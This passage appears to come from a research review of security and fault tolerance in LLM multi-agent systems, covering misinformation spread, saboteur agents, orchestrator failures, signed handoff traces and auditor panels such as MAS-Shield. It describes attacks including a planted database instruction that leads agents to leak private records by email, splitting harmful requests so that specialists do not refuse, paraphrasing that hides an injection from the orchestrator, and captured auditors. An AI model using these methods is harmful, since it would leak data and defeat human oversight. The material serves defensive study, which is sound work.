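Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, tested a deliberate fault that could spread from agent to agent. Their main experiment used six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which they instructed to defend a wrong answer and to explain why agents that disagreed were mistaken. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer nine times after reading its neighbours' answers and reasons. The tasks were to judge 153 factual statements, answer 127 commonsense questions and solve 113 mathematics problems. The score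 was the average accuracy of the honest agents, and the group did not vote on a final answer.

The table gives the honest agents' accuracy on the factual statements after the last round.

| Graph | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Ring | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Binary tree | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Star | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
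| Complete graph | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

In the star with one attacker, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8%, a relative drop of 29.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable to misinformation, but the number of channels does not fully explain the results. With one attacker, the complete graph had the most channels but did better than every other graph except the chain. The tree did much worse than the chain, although it had equally few channels.

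The number of honest neighbours may explain more. The outer agents in this experiment's star were probably also connected in a ring, because the efficiency score that Yu and colleagues report for it, which depends on the distances between agents, fits a graph with ten channels rather than the five of a plain star. With the attacker at the hub, each outer agent would have heard from the attacker and two honest neighbours. In the complete graph, each honest agent heard from the attacker and four honest agents. When a second attacker was added, each honest agent in the complete graph heard from two attackers and three honest agents, and the complete graph lost most of its advantage over the star.

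On the commonsense questions, the star's accuracy was only two percentage points lower with the attacker at the hub (53.5%) than at the edge (55.5%). If the outer agents did form a ring, an attacker among them could reach two neighbours without going through the hub, whereas in a plain star an honest hub could have refused to pass the lie on.

The attackers' lies also had to be believable to do much damage. On the mathematics problems, one attacker did little damage in any graph, and the complete graph had the highest final accuracy, 85.8%. Agents may resist false calculations better because they can redo them. Attackers who defended prejudiced statements had almost no effect on the honest agents, who still rejected nearly all of those statements.

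Yu and colleagues also claim that larger systems are more vulnerable, but their evidence for this is weaker. Adding attackers clearly did harm. When they added honest agents to a star with one attacker, accuracy fell from 74.9% with seven honest agents to 71.1% with nine, but both figures are higher than the 66.8% in the main experiment, which had five. The results show that adding honest agents brings limited benefits, but they don't establish that size itself is dangerous.

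The results also depend on the model. When the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy on the factual statements was 28.6% in the chain and 9.4% in the star. Both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

### Saboteurs, judges and fixers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time unreliable in six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes on purpose, or inserted errors into its messages. These faults were meant to escape notice, whereas the attackers in *NetSafe* argued openly. The agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

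Average scores fell by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 points in flat systems, where all agents exchange messages in both directions, and 5.5 points in hierarchical systems. Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical designs for this reason. But the hierarchical system in *When Messages Go Wrong* did as badly as the sequential one.

The two studies use "hierarchical" for different arrangements. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, several agents worked on the same subtask and an agent above them compared their versions, so it had a chance to detect an error in one of them. In the other study, a supervisor depended on a single worker and had nothing to compare the worker's evidence with. The protection seems to have come from having several versions of the work and an honest agent to choose between them, not from the supervisor alone.

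In the hierarchical systems in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic at the top that produced the final result. The comparison therefore cannot show what happens when the top agent fails, which is what critics of central auditors worry about. It is closer to the theorem about trusted nodes, in which a secure hub protects the other nodes.

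In a smaller test on code generation, Huang and colleagues made higher-level agents faulty. In MetaGPT, a chain that imitates a software company, the score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who gives the programmer its requirements. In Camel, where one agent instructs another, the score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty instructor. These differences are modest, and neither system is one of the hierarchical designs, but they suggest that faults in agents that direct others do more damage. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders who infer the graph from agents' messages can identify its central nodes. A fixed graph makes such agents easier to target, because outsiders can attack the same nodes in later runs.

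McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, point out that the chains Huang and colleagues tested had no means of correcting mistakes, which is another possible explanation for their poor result. They built a similar chain based on MetaGPT, in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer work in turn, and a tester then reviews the code but cannot change it. They ran the chain on 164 short programming problems, using ten models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families. In half of the runs, they instructed the engineer to insert subtle bugs.

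The malicious instructions did more harm with larger models. With the smallest Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters), the engineer solved only 23.2% of the problems with or without them. With the largest (27 billion), the success rate fell from 97.6% to 43.9%.

McAllister and colleagues then added a fixer agent that could rewrite the code if the tester reported problems. With the fixer, the largest Qwen model solved 97.0% of the problems despite the saboteur, compared with 97.6% with no saboteur. For the largest Gemma model, the fixer reduced the damage from 23.8 points to 2.4. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the fixer was no more capable than the saboteur. More capable models were better at both sabotage and repair. In models with 9 billion parameters or more, where the saboteur did the most damage, the fixer undid most of it.

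Huang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they added an "inspector" to Self-collaboration, a three-agent chain. The inspector intercepted every message and corrected any errors it found, which makes it a central auditor with the power to rewrite messages. The faulty agent had reduced the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the inspector raised it to 74.4. When the researchers also told every agent to challenge the work it received, the score reached 75.0, which recovered 96.4% of the loss.

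These results weaken the case that chains are inherently brittle. However, the experiment did not test an attacker who controlled the fixer, the last agent to change the code, and the saboteur did not adapt to the tester's reports. The chain was also less isolated than its graph suggests, because each agent could read everything that earlier agents had written, so a tester could compare the engineer's code with the original specification. McAllister and colleagues warn that a malicious architect might corrupt the design documents that the fixer relies on, and that subtle bugs are probably harder to find in large software projects.

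### Harmful requests from users

The choice of graph also matters when every agent works properly but the user is malicious. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 in a coding environment and 44 on a desktop computer. They compared 13 designs that differed in the agents' roles, the communication graph and how much of one another's work the agents could see. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful tasks that the system completed.

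A single agent running on GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. A star with an orchestrator and two specialists completed 38%, and was slightly more accurate on harmless tasks (95.2% compared with 92.9%). Because this compares one agent with a team, it does not isolate the effect of the graph. A separate comparison used the same four specialist roles in a star, a chain and a mesh, in which agents message one another directly with no coordinator.

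| Harmful tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous of the three graphs in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two environments. The desktop figures are uncertain because the star and the chain differ by only three tasks. The mesh was the least dangerous in the browser, but it was less accurate than the star on harmless tasks there (81.0% versus 97.6%).

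None of the 13 designs was safest everywhere. In the browser, the safest was a star in which the orchestrator directed a single agent one step at a time, which completed 3% of the harmful tasks. In the coding environment, the same design completed 25%, while a lone agent was safest at 9.4%. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues stress in a summary on the forum LessWrong that they did not prove that a universally safe design is impossible. They also did not test agents whose job is to monitor the others, so the results provide little evidence about central auditors.

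The differences may depend partly on how much of the task each agent can see. In the star, the orchestrator can split a harmful request into steps that look innocent, and the specialists never see the whole request. GPT-4o refused 75% of the harmful browser requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but 45% as a star of specialists. In the mesh, where every agent could see the full goal, it refused 78%. The coding chain refused only 8.1% at this stage, perhaps because each agent received what looked like an ordinary specification from the one before.

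Giving agents more information did not reliably make them safer. When Hagag and colleagues gave all the agents in the mesh a shared record of everything that had happened, the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding environment but rose from 13.6% to 18.2% on the desktop. They describe their explanations for these results as tentative.

The model also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any design and at most 3% of the browser tasks. But changing the model hardly helped when messages were lost. A stronger model may recognise a harmful purpose from a small part of the task, but it cannot reconstruct missing evidence in the same way.

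### When an extra channel helps

An extra channel can be both useful and dangerous for the seven agents that pay suppliers through a central hub. With a direct channel from the invoice reader, the payment agent would still receive a supplier's account number if the hub lost it. If the hub altered the number, the payment agent would have two different versions and could stop the payment.

Suppose an attacker has taken control of the invoice reader, which sends a false number with a plausible explanation for the change. Without the extra channel, an honest hub could compare the number with the supplier's record and block it. The channel removed one weakness but creates another, because the false number now reaches the payment agent without that check.

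Extra channels can also protect an agent against persuasion if they bring it more honest opinions. This would explain why the complete graph resisted one liar in *NetSafe* better than the star did, despite having more channels. But the opinions have to be independent. If the liar has already convinced an agent's neighbours, extra channels from them only carry the same lie again, which may make it look better supported than it is.

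This account fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. Two teams (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues; Zhou, Liu and colleagues) studied lost messages and random answers, while Yu and colleagues studied persuasive lies. The three teams also used different graphs, models and tasks. A better test would inject both kinds of fault into the same graphs, with the same models and tasks, and add channels one at a time.

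What a channel carries probably matters as much as its position. The extra channel in *When Messages Go Wrong* carried the worker's original evidence, while the channels in *NetSafe* carried each agent's answer and its arguments for it. Using spare channels only for original records, such as the invoice itself, would therefore give a captured agent fewer opportunities to argue for its answer, though it would not help if the record were false.

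Fixed graphs can withstand some faults. One extra channel can keep most runs from failing when a message is lost, a well-designed graph can survive many random failures, and a chain with an honest agent that fixes errors can undo most sabotage. But designers have to choose a graph before they know which fault will occur. The chain that best contained misinformation in *NetSafe* resembles the sequential system that failed in almost every run when evidence went missing. Changing the graph during a run could avoid the need to choose in advance, but only if something first identifies the fault correctly.

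## Experiments with a central orchestrator and without one

In most of the experiments on fixed graphs, researchers made an ordinary agent faulty rather than the central one. Other researchers have studied orchestrators directly, or compared systems with and without one. Their results support some of the complaints about central control, but also show that removing the orchestrator creates new problems.

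### How often the orchestrator is to blame

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failures in four kinds of system, one each for writing research reports, writing code, operating a web browser and answering questions from retrieved documents. In each system, an orchestrator running on GPT-4o directed two to four specialist agents, called executors. The researchers classified the failures by hand, blaming the orchestrator for bad plans and for giving work to the wrong executor, and the executors for errors in using tools.

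On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures and the executors caused 32.3%. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in the system that answered questions from documents, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Even in the web browser, where the executors did worst, the orchestrator caused 63.8% of failures.

These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's own weakness. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator can often notice a bad result and reorganise the work, but this gives it more to reason about. If it then makes a mistake, the failure counts against the orchestrator, even though the original problem came from an executor.

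The shares also cannot show whether removing the orchestrator would help, because all four systems had one. Without an orchestrator, the other agents would have to plan the work, and they might make the same mistakes.

### Why orchestrators lose track

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to growing uncertainty about which executor to call next. At each step, the orchestrator gives every executor a probability, pᵢ, of being the right choice. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads these probabilities:

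H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With seven executors, entropy is zero if the orchestrator is certain and about 2.8 bits if all seven seem equally likely. The researchers model its change over time as follows:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The sine term describes an orchestrator that tries different approaches and gradually settles on one. A is the size of the oscillations, and γ is the rate at which they die away. The logarithmic term describes how uncertainty rises as the task's history grows longer and harder to use. A larger β means the orchestrator copes less well with a long history. H₀ is a constant level of uncertainty.

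Tests of the model used seven executors and 679 generated tasks. At the first step, the orchestrators chose one executor about 68% of the time and another 30%. By the sixth step, no executor dominated, and three of them received 21.6%, 20.0% and 17.6% of the calls. In a longer test of 12 steps, higher entropy was associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.73).

This is weak evidence that uncertainty causes the errors, since both could rise because later steps are harder. The call counts also combine many models and tasks, and different tasks may need different executors by the sixth step. The equation has six adjustable parameters, and the researchers fitted it mainly to six steps, so a close fit is not surprising.

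In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the executors' outputs with correct evidence. A fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and β from 0.47 to 0.16. When they inserted errors instead, A rose to 9.85. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore came from the executors' outputs, which is another reason not to attribute two thirds of the failures to the orchestrator alone.

Longer reasoning did not make GPT-5 a better orchestrator. It got 25.1% of steps right when set to reason at length, and 30.2% on a lower setting that used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's own reasoning crowds out its instructions and the executors' reports. All the models in this comparison are now at least a year old, so newer ones may not have this weakness.

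### When only the orchestrator sees the whole system

In many systems, only the orchestrator knows which other agents exist. This should limit the damage a captured agent can do, because it doesn't know what the other agents could do for it. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can get around this limit by going through the orchestrator.

The test system had an orchestrator, an agent that searched a staff database and an agent that sent emails. The database agent could read private records only when an authorised employee was using the system, so an attacker could not ask for them directly. Instead, the attacker planted an instruction in the public part of the database and waited for an authorised employee to ask an ordinary question.

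When the attack worked, the database agent read the planted instruction, retrieved the private records and persuaded the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The email agent received what looked like a normal request from its usual source. It did not know that the database agent existed, so it had little chance of noticing anything wrong. Only the orchestrator could connect the retrieval with the email request, and it had already accepted the instruction.

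Four of the five models leaked records at least once in the main tests, which ran each model 3,000 times. GPT-4.1-mini leaked them in about one of every four to nine queries, depending on the conditions. o4-mini leaked them once, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The system still leaked records about once in every 6 to 16 queries when the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious text. When the models were swapped, the system leaked records at most once in every 84 queries, and never in four of the six conditions.

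Naik and colleagues also tested the database agent with and without an orchestrator. Here the attacker wanted the private records copied into the public part of the database. GPT-4.1 did this about once in every 167 to 250 queries when users dealt with the database agent directly, and once in every 42 to 63 when they went through an orchestrator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator made leaks slightly rarer. Adding a central agent can make the same attack easier or harder, depending on the model.

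The researchers recommend placing monitors before and after every exchange, including those between agents, and alerting a human to anything suspicious. They did not test this setup. A monitor on the database agent's input would at least receive the original instruction instead of a paraphrase.

### Does a central check stop errors from multiplying?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest experimental case for an orchestrator. It compares five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, this gave 260 combinations.

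In the "independent" arrangement, agents work separately and a final component joins their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the results. In the "decentralised" arrangement, all the agents debate one another until they settle on an answer. The "hybrid" arrangement has an orchestrator and some direct channels between the other agents.

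| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | None |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the text of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks. The researchers put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The average completion rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for centralised ones and 0.98 for decentralised ones. After the researchers accounted for other features of a system's coordination, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict how many tasks the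 system completed.

The drop in error amplification from 17.2 to 4.4 shows the value of checking rather than of having a centre. The independent arrangement also has a centre, because every agent reports to a component that joins the answers without checking them. A better way to judge the value of a central checker is to compare the centralised arrangement with the decentralised one, where agents check one another. The centralised arrangement had less error amplification (4.4 compared with 7.8), but the two completed almost the same share of tasks.

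*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a checking hub helps. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task and make an error with probability p, and one uncaught error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure without checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If a hub catches a share d of the errors, each agent's chance of an uncaught error falls from p to p(1 − d). With four agents and an error rate of 5%, the chance of failure is 18.5% without a hub and 4.9% with a hub that catches three quarters of the errors.

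This calculation leaves out any errors that the hub introduces. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents in their main comparison, so under these assumptions the chance of failure could rise at most fourfold. This confirms that the figure of 17.2 measures something other than failed tasks.

The orchestrator was better at catching some types of error. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3% in centralised systems and 11.2% in decentralised ones, and the rates of logical contradictions were 9.1% and 11.5%. This makes sense, since an orchestrator that receives every report can compare them. Both arrangements had the same rate of accumulated numerical errors, such as those from rounding, at 18.3%.

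Whether centralised or decentralised systems completed more tasks depended on the type of work. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, centralised systems beat a single agent by 80.8% and decentralised ones beat it by 74.5%. On web research, the gains were 0.2% and 9.2% respectively. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, centralised systems did 50.3% worse than a single agent and decentralised ones did 41.5% worse.

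Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within centralised systems on web research. Giving the stronger model to the workers worked better than giving it to the orchestrator. Like the leaks through a weak database agent, this suggests that the orchestrator is not always the component most worth strengthening.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence against the hub. It models the spread of an error as an infection. An error grows at first if βρ > δ, where β is the rate at which the error passes along a channel, δ is the rate at which agents recover and ρ measures how densely the graph is connected. This β is unrelated to the one in the entropy equation. Its fitted value was 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a decentralised mesh. These values alone don't show which graph spreads errors faster, because ρ also differs between graphs and is about 2.4 in a star of seven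 agents and 6 in a complete graph. But in the observed runs, errors did spread rapidly through the star and build up more slowly in the mesh.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. *From Spark to Fire* tracked how much of the system an error had reached. A hub may notice and stop an error by comparing the other agents' reports, but if it accepts the error, it can pass it to all of them at once.

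### Checking once or at every step

Caldeira and Banerjee's *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, presented at the International Conference on AI Research (ICAIR) in 2025, compared different places to put checks in a system of three agents. One agent classified a question, the next found an answer and the third shortened it. The centralised version checked only the final answer. The distributed version checked each agent's output before passing it to the next agent, and an agent could try again if its output failed. The hybrid version skipped checks when the system's confidence in the information it had found was high.

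| | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Transparency (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

The test used only 50 reading-comprehension questions, and a language model scored task completion and transparency. With so few questions, a difference of 0.01 in task completion means little. The test included no attacker. The transparency score measured how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, not whether an auditor could find the cause of a failure.

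The clearest result is that the distributed version took almost five times as long as the centralised one. But the two versions differed in both the number and the location of their checks, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the slowdown. A central auditor that checked every step might be just as slow.

### One malicious agent and no coordinator

In hop-by-hop delegation, agents pass work from one to the next without an orchestrator. *PANDA* (2026) includes this kind of delegation in a design that aims to remove single points of failure. It can detect crashed agents, broken connections and malformed outputs, and still complete the task, but it does not defend against malicious agents.

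*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, by Laws, Lazou and colleagues, tested what one such agent could do in AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system. Each of the four agents held only part of the information needed to answer a question. The researchers ran 20 questions five times each and chose the malicious agent at random. The table gives the results with GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, for runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

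| What the malicious agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Returns a false answer to the user | 100% of tasks fail |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% of tasks fail |
| Tells another agent to return a false answer | 86% of tasks fail |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% of tasks fail |
| Alters the record of completed work | 43% of tasks fail |
| Pads the task with extra text | 7.7 times the input tokens |
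| Declares itself the coordinator | 5.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the running time |
| Asks another agent for its stored past tasks | 94% of the relevant ones leak |

The failure rates count only tasks that the system solved when no agent was malicious, and they exclude runs that never reached the malicious agent. An agent that returned false answers received the task in 71% of runs, so it made the system fail about 71% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. That is still a large share for one of four agents with no special position in the design.

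Padding increased the amount of text agents read but not the amount they wrote, and it raised the running time by only 30%. The largest slowdown, a factor of 3.2, occurred when an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, declared itself the coordinator.

A malicious agent can create a central hub, even in a system designed to avoid one, by declaring itself the coordinator. It rewrites the task to say that all work must go through it and that only it may return the result. The other agents often comply because the system gives them no indication that the user never gave this instruction.

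### A signed record of every handoff

Laws and colleagues designed a record, called a verified execution trace, that travels with the task and shows who did what, instead of adding an orchestrator. The trace combines digital signatures with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from messages. Any change to a message changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same one.

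The trace builds up as follows:

1. The user writes the task and adds a unique task number, a deadline and a list of agents that may work on it. The user signs this message and sends it to an agent.
2. The agent does part of the task. It then writes a message that contains its result, the remaining work, the time, the step number and the names of the sender and receiver. It also copies in the task number, the deadline and the list of permitted agents.
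3. The agent adds the hash of the previous message, signs the new message and attaches it to the trace.
4. The next agent receives the whole trace, checks it and continues in the same way.
5. The agent that completes the task sends the final result and the full trace to the user.

Signatures alone would show who wrote each message, but not which earlier message it followed. A malicious agent could then remove a message or change the order. The hashes prevent this by linking each message to the one before.

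For example, suppose an invoice reader reports a supplier's account number, a currency agent converts the amount, and a payment agent then tries to make it look as if the reader reported a different account. The payment agent cannot sign a new message in the reader's name. Swapping in another message that the reader had signed would break the link, because the currency agent's signed message contains the hash of the original.

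Before accepting work, each receiving agent verifies the signature on the latest message, or the signatures and hashes in the whole trace. It confirms that the message came from the stated sender, that it is the intended receiver, and that the user permitted both agents to work on the task. It then compares the task number, deadline and list of agents with the user's signed originals. It also checks the time and step number, and rejects any step of the task that it has already accepted, so that an attacker cannot make it repeat work.

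Checking the whole trace took very little time compared with the language model calls, so Laws and colleagues recommend checking it at every step. The agents can then detect tampering immediately, even though none of them is in charge.

### What the auditor checks afterwards

The auditor examines the complete trace after the task has ended. It first runs checks that need no language model. It verifies every signature and hash, confirms that the user's conditions stayed the same throughout, and confirms that the receiver of each message was the sender of the next. It also checks that the steps are numbered consecutively, that the times are in order, and that the last message gives the user a result.

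These checks cannot detect an agent that follows all the rules but lies about its work. The auditor therefore gives a language model a plain summary of each step, listing the work the agent received, the part it kept, the result it produced and the part it passed on. The summary also includes the number of handoffs and the total time, which can reveal attempts to waste resources. The model must name one agent as the culprit and explain its choice.

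Sometimes the auditor can only narrow the suspects to two. If an agent rejects a message for an invalid signature, the sender may have sent a bad message or the receiver may be accusing it falsely. The auditor then blames both. Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a reputation score, because a malicious agent should appear in such disputes repeatedly, with different partners.

The auditor handles a missing result similarly. It asks the agents for the longest trace each received, finds the last valid handoff and blames both the sender and the receiver. Under the protocol's assumptions, the work could not have stalled there if both agents were honest, because the receiver would have got the message in time and either passed the work on or returned a result.

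A malicious agent might also send two versions of the same step to different agents. If the auditor obtains both signed versions, they prove that the sender cheated, because an honest agent signs only one message for each step. The protocol can detect this but not prevent it, so both versions may have consequences before anyone compares them.

### How well the auditor named the culprit

Laws and colleagues tested the method on 13 attacks with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents blamed included the malicious one in 98% of cases on average. Random guessing among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

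That average includes four attacks that receiving agents detected during the run, such as rewriting the task and altering the record of completed work. In those cases the auditor always named the culprit but also named one innocent agent, so average precision was lower, at 83%. Precision here is the share of the blame placed on the malicious agent, so it is 50% when the auditor names two suspects and one is guilty.

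The language model handled the other nine attacks. It did worst on false intermediate results, where it identified the culprit 83% of the time. It identified 92% of the agents that wasted time by always passing work to the least capable agent, and at least 99% of the culprits in each of the remaining seven attacks. An audit took about three seconds.

The auditor's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. With instructions adapted from earlier research, which asked for the agent that had made a mistake, the auditor identified the culprit in 64% of cases across seven attacks. Describing an adversary and its possible goals raised this to 96%. Adding descriptions of the specific attacks raised it only to 97%.

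The experiment measured how well the auditor chose between suspects, but not whether it could detect an attack or how often it would raise a false alarm. The instructions stated that exactly one agent was malicious and required the model to name an agent even if none looked suspicious. With these instructions, it would accuse an innocent agent after every honest run.

Laws and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that users would request an audit only when they suspected a problem. That works for wrong answers and long delays, but less well for leaks, because the system still answered at least 83% of questions correctly while its agents leaked their stored tasks. A user who received a correct answer would have little reason to request an audit.

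The attacks also came from the earlier runs on the undefended system, so the malicious agents had no chance to adapt to the auditor. The researchers assume that malicious agents do not work together and that the auditor is honest. An attacker could break the first assumption by controlling several agents, and the second by influencing the auditor's language model through text in the trace.

### One complete record, several possible judges

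A typical central auditor collects the record, judges it and decides whether the work may continue. With the signed trace, one party doesn't have to do all three. The agents build the record together and check parts of it as they work, and the user receives all of it. Any user or trusted third party with access to the system can then run the audit.

This separation removes some of the dangers of a central auditor. If an auditor crashes after the task, someone else can audit the same trace, and the agents can continue with other tasks in the meantime. An auditor captured by an attacker may accuse the wrong agent, but it cannot secretly change what honest agents signed. Other auditors should get the same result when they repeat the signature and hash checks, but they may disagree about the language model's verdict, which is one reason to give the same record to a committee.

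Someone still has to examine the whole record, because observers who each see only part of it can miss harm that appears only when the parts are viewed together.

The design also requires everyone to trust the directory that links each signing key to an agent, and its proofs assume that the user is honest. An audit can't reverse a payment that an agent has already sent, so a system might still need to check irreversible actions beforehand, and whoever performs that check could again become a single point of failure. Passing the whole trace along also lets later agents read everything earlier agents wrote in it, which may be unacceptable if the agents belong to different companies.

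A trace can have valid signatures and still contain false statements. The auditor cannot tell from the trace whether an agent consulted the document it cites, or what the agent did outside the recorded messages. To discover that an invoice reader had reported a false account number, the auditor would need the original invoice or another independent source.

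## One auditor, many auditors and auditors chosen by lot

A signed record lets several auditors judge the same work, but extra auditors cost money and do not necessarily judge better. Several teams have designed systems in which auditors vote, auditors are drawn at random, or agents check one another. Most of these teams justify the expense on the grounds that a single auditor is weak, so it helps to know how weak one auditor is.

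### How much a single auditor recovers

In a preliminary test for MAS-Shield, Wang and colleagues had agents answer commonsense questions while one of them tried to mislead the rest. The agents were connected in a chain, ring, star, tree or complete graph. Averaged over the five graphs, accuracy was 90.7% without an attack, 67.2% under attack, and 81.4% under attack with one auditor. The auditor recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy.

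In a harsher test, the attacker also controlled the auditor. Accuracy fell to 53.4%, compared with 67.2% when the system had no auditor. This is direct evidence for the critics' claim that a captured auditor can compromise the integrity of the whole system.

A company may still be better off with an auditor. If an honest auditor gives 81.4% accuracy and a captured one gives 53.4%, having an auditor raises average accuracy unless the attacker captures it more than about half the time. This estimate combines two different tests and is a poor guide to rare but very harmful errors. An attacker who can capture the auditor at will would do so every time, and the auditor would then lower average accuracy.

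Wang and colleagues ran a third version in which they picked the corrupt auditor at random, so the single judge was corrupt about one time in six. Accuracy averaged 83.8%, higher than in the preliminary test. If a corrupt judge did as badly here as in the harsher test, an honest one must have reached about 90%, close to the full MAS-Shield system's 89.7%. The tests may have used different auditors. If so, much of the shortfall in the preliminary test came from a poor auditor rather than from having only one.

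### How MAS-Shield divides the work

MAS-Shield separates the agents that do the task, called workers, from a pool of auditors. It saves money by checking only some workers and by calling its stronger auditors only when a cheaper one objects.

It starts by ranking the workers by their position in the communication graph. Each worker's score is the sum of three measures, all scaled to a maximum of one:

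S = D + B + C

D is the share of other agents that the worker has a channel to. B is the share of shortest paths between other agents that pass through the worker, and C is higher when the worker can reach the other agents in fewer steps. With the standard definitions, the hub of a seven-agent star scores 3 and each outer agent scores about 0.7. MAS-Shield audits the 30% of workers with the highest scores. If a worker's output passes, the system also accepts the steps that led to it, and if the output fails, the system checks those steps to find the source of the error.

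Ranking helps most when some agents are much better connected than others. In the star graph, accuracy under attack was 90.8% when the system ranked the workers and 85.7% when it chose them at random. In the ring graph, where every worker has the same score, the difference was only 0.3 points. But the ranking doesn't depend on the agents' tools, so the payment agent in the supplier example would get no more priority than the currency agent.

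For each output it checks, MAS-Shield draws three light auditors at random from the pool. These are small models that return only "pass" or "escalate". If all three return "pass", the output goes through. Otherwise, it goes to the whole panel of stronger auditors, which decides by majority vote.

The design assumes that fewer than a third of the auditors are malicious. If honest auditors never made mistakes, a majority vote would need only an honest majority, so the stricter limit leaves room for honest mistakes. With 30 auditors, nine of them malicious, the panel blocks a false output even if six of the 21 honest auditors wrongly approve it.

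The main experiment had six workers, one of them malicious, and six auditors. On the commonsense questions, MAS-Shield reached 89.7% accuracy under attack, recovering about 95% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Its accuracy was the same when a corrupt auditor worked with the malicious worker, while accuracy with the captured single judge fell to 53.4%. Wang and colleagues report that MAS-Shield recovered 92.5% of the loss across four sets of questions.

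The two rounds of auditing also reduced false alarms. When there was no attack, the light auditors alone wrongly flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of cases, and the panel's vote cut this to between 1.9% and 3.1%. Because the panel met only after an objection, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time when there was no attack, compared with 48.0% for a defence that used majority voting throughout.

The experiment could not test the random draw properly, though, because with six auditors, "fewer than a third" means at most one corrupt auditor, so any three the system draws include at least two honest ones. The support for the draw in larger pools comes from a calculation.

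### The odds of drawing corrupt auditors

If f of n auditors are corrupt and the system draws m of them, the chance that all m are corrupt is the number of ways to choose m corrupt auditors divided by the number of ways to choose any m:

P = C(f, m) / C(n, m)

If nine of 30 auditors are corrupt and three are drawn by lot, the chance that all three are corrupt is about 2.1% (84 of 4,060 possible groups). Drawing four auditors lowers the chance that all are corrupt to about 0.5%, and drawing five lowers it to about 0.1%.

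The rule for combining the auditors' verdicts matters as much as the draw.

| Three auditors drawn from 30, nine of them corrupt | Chance |
|---|---|
| All three are corrupt and can pass a false output unanimously | 2.1% |
| At least two are corrupt and would control a majority vote | 20.7% |
| At least one is corrupt and can call the whole panel | 67.2% |

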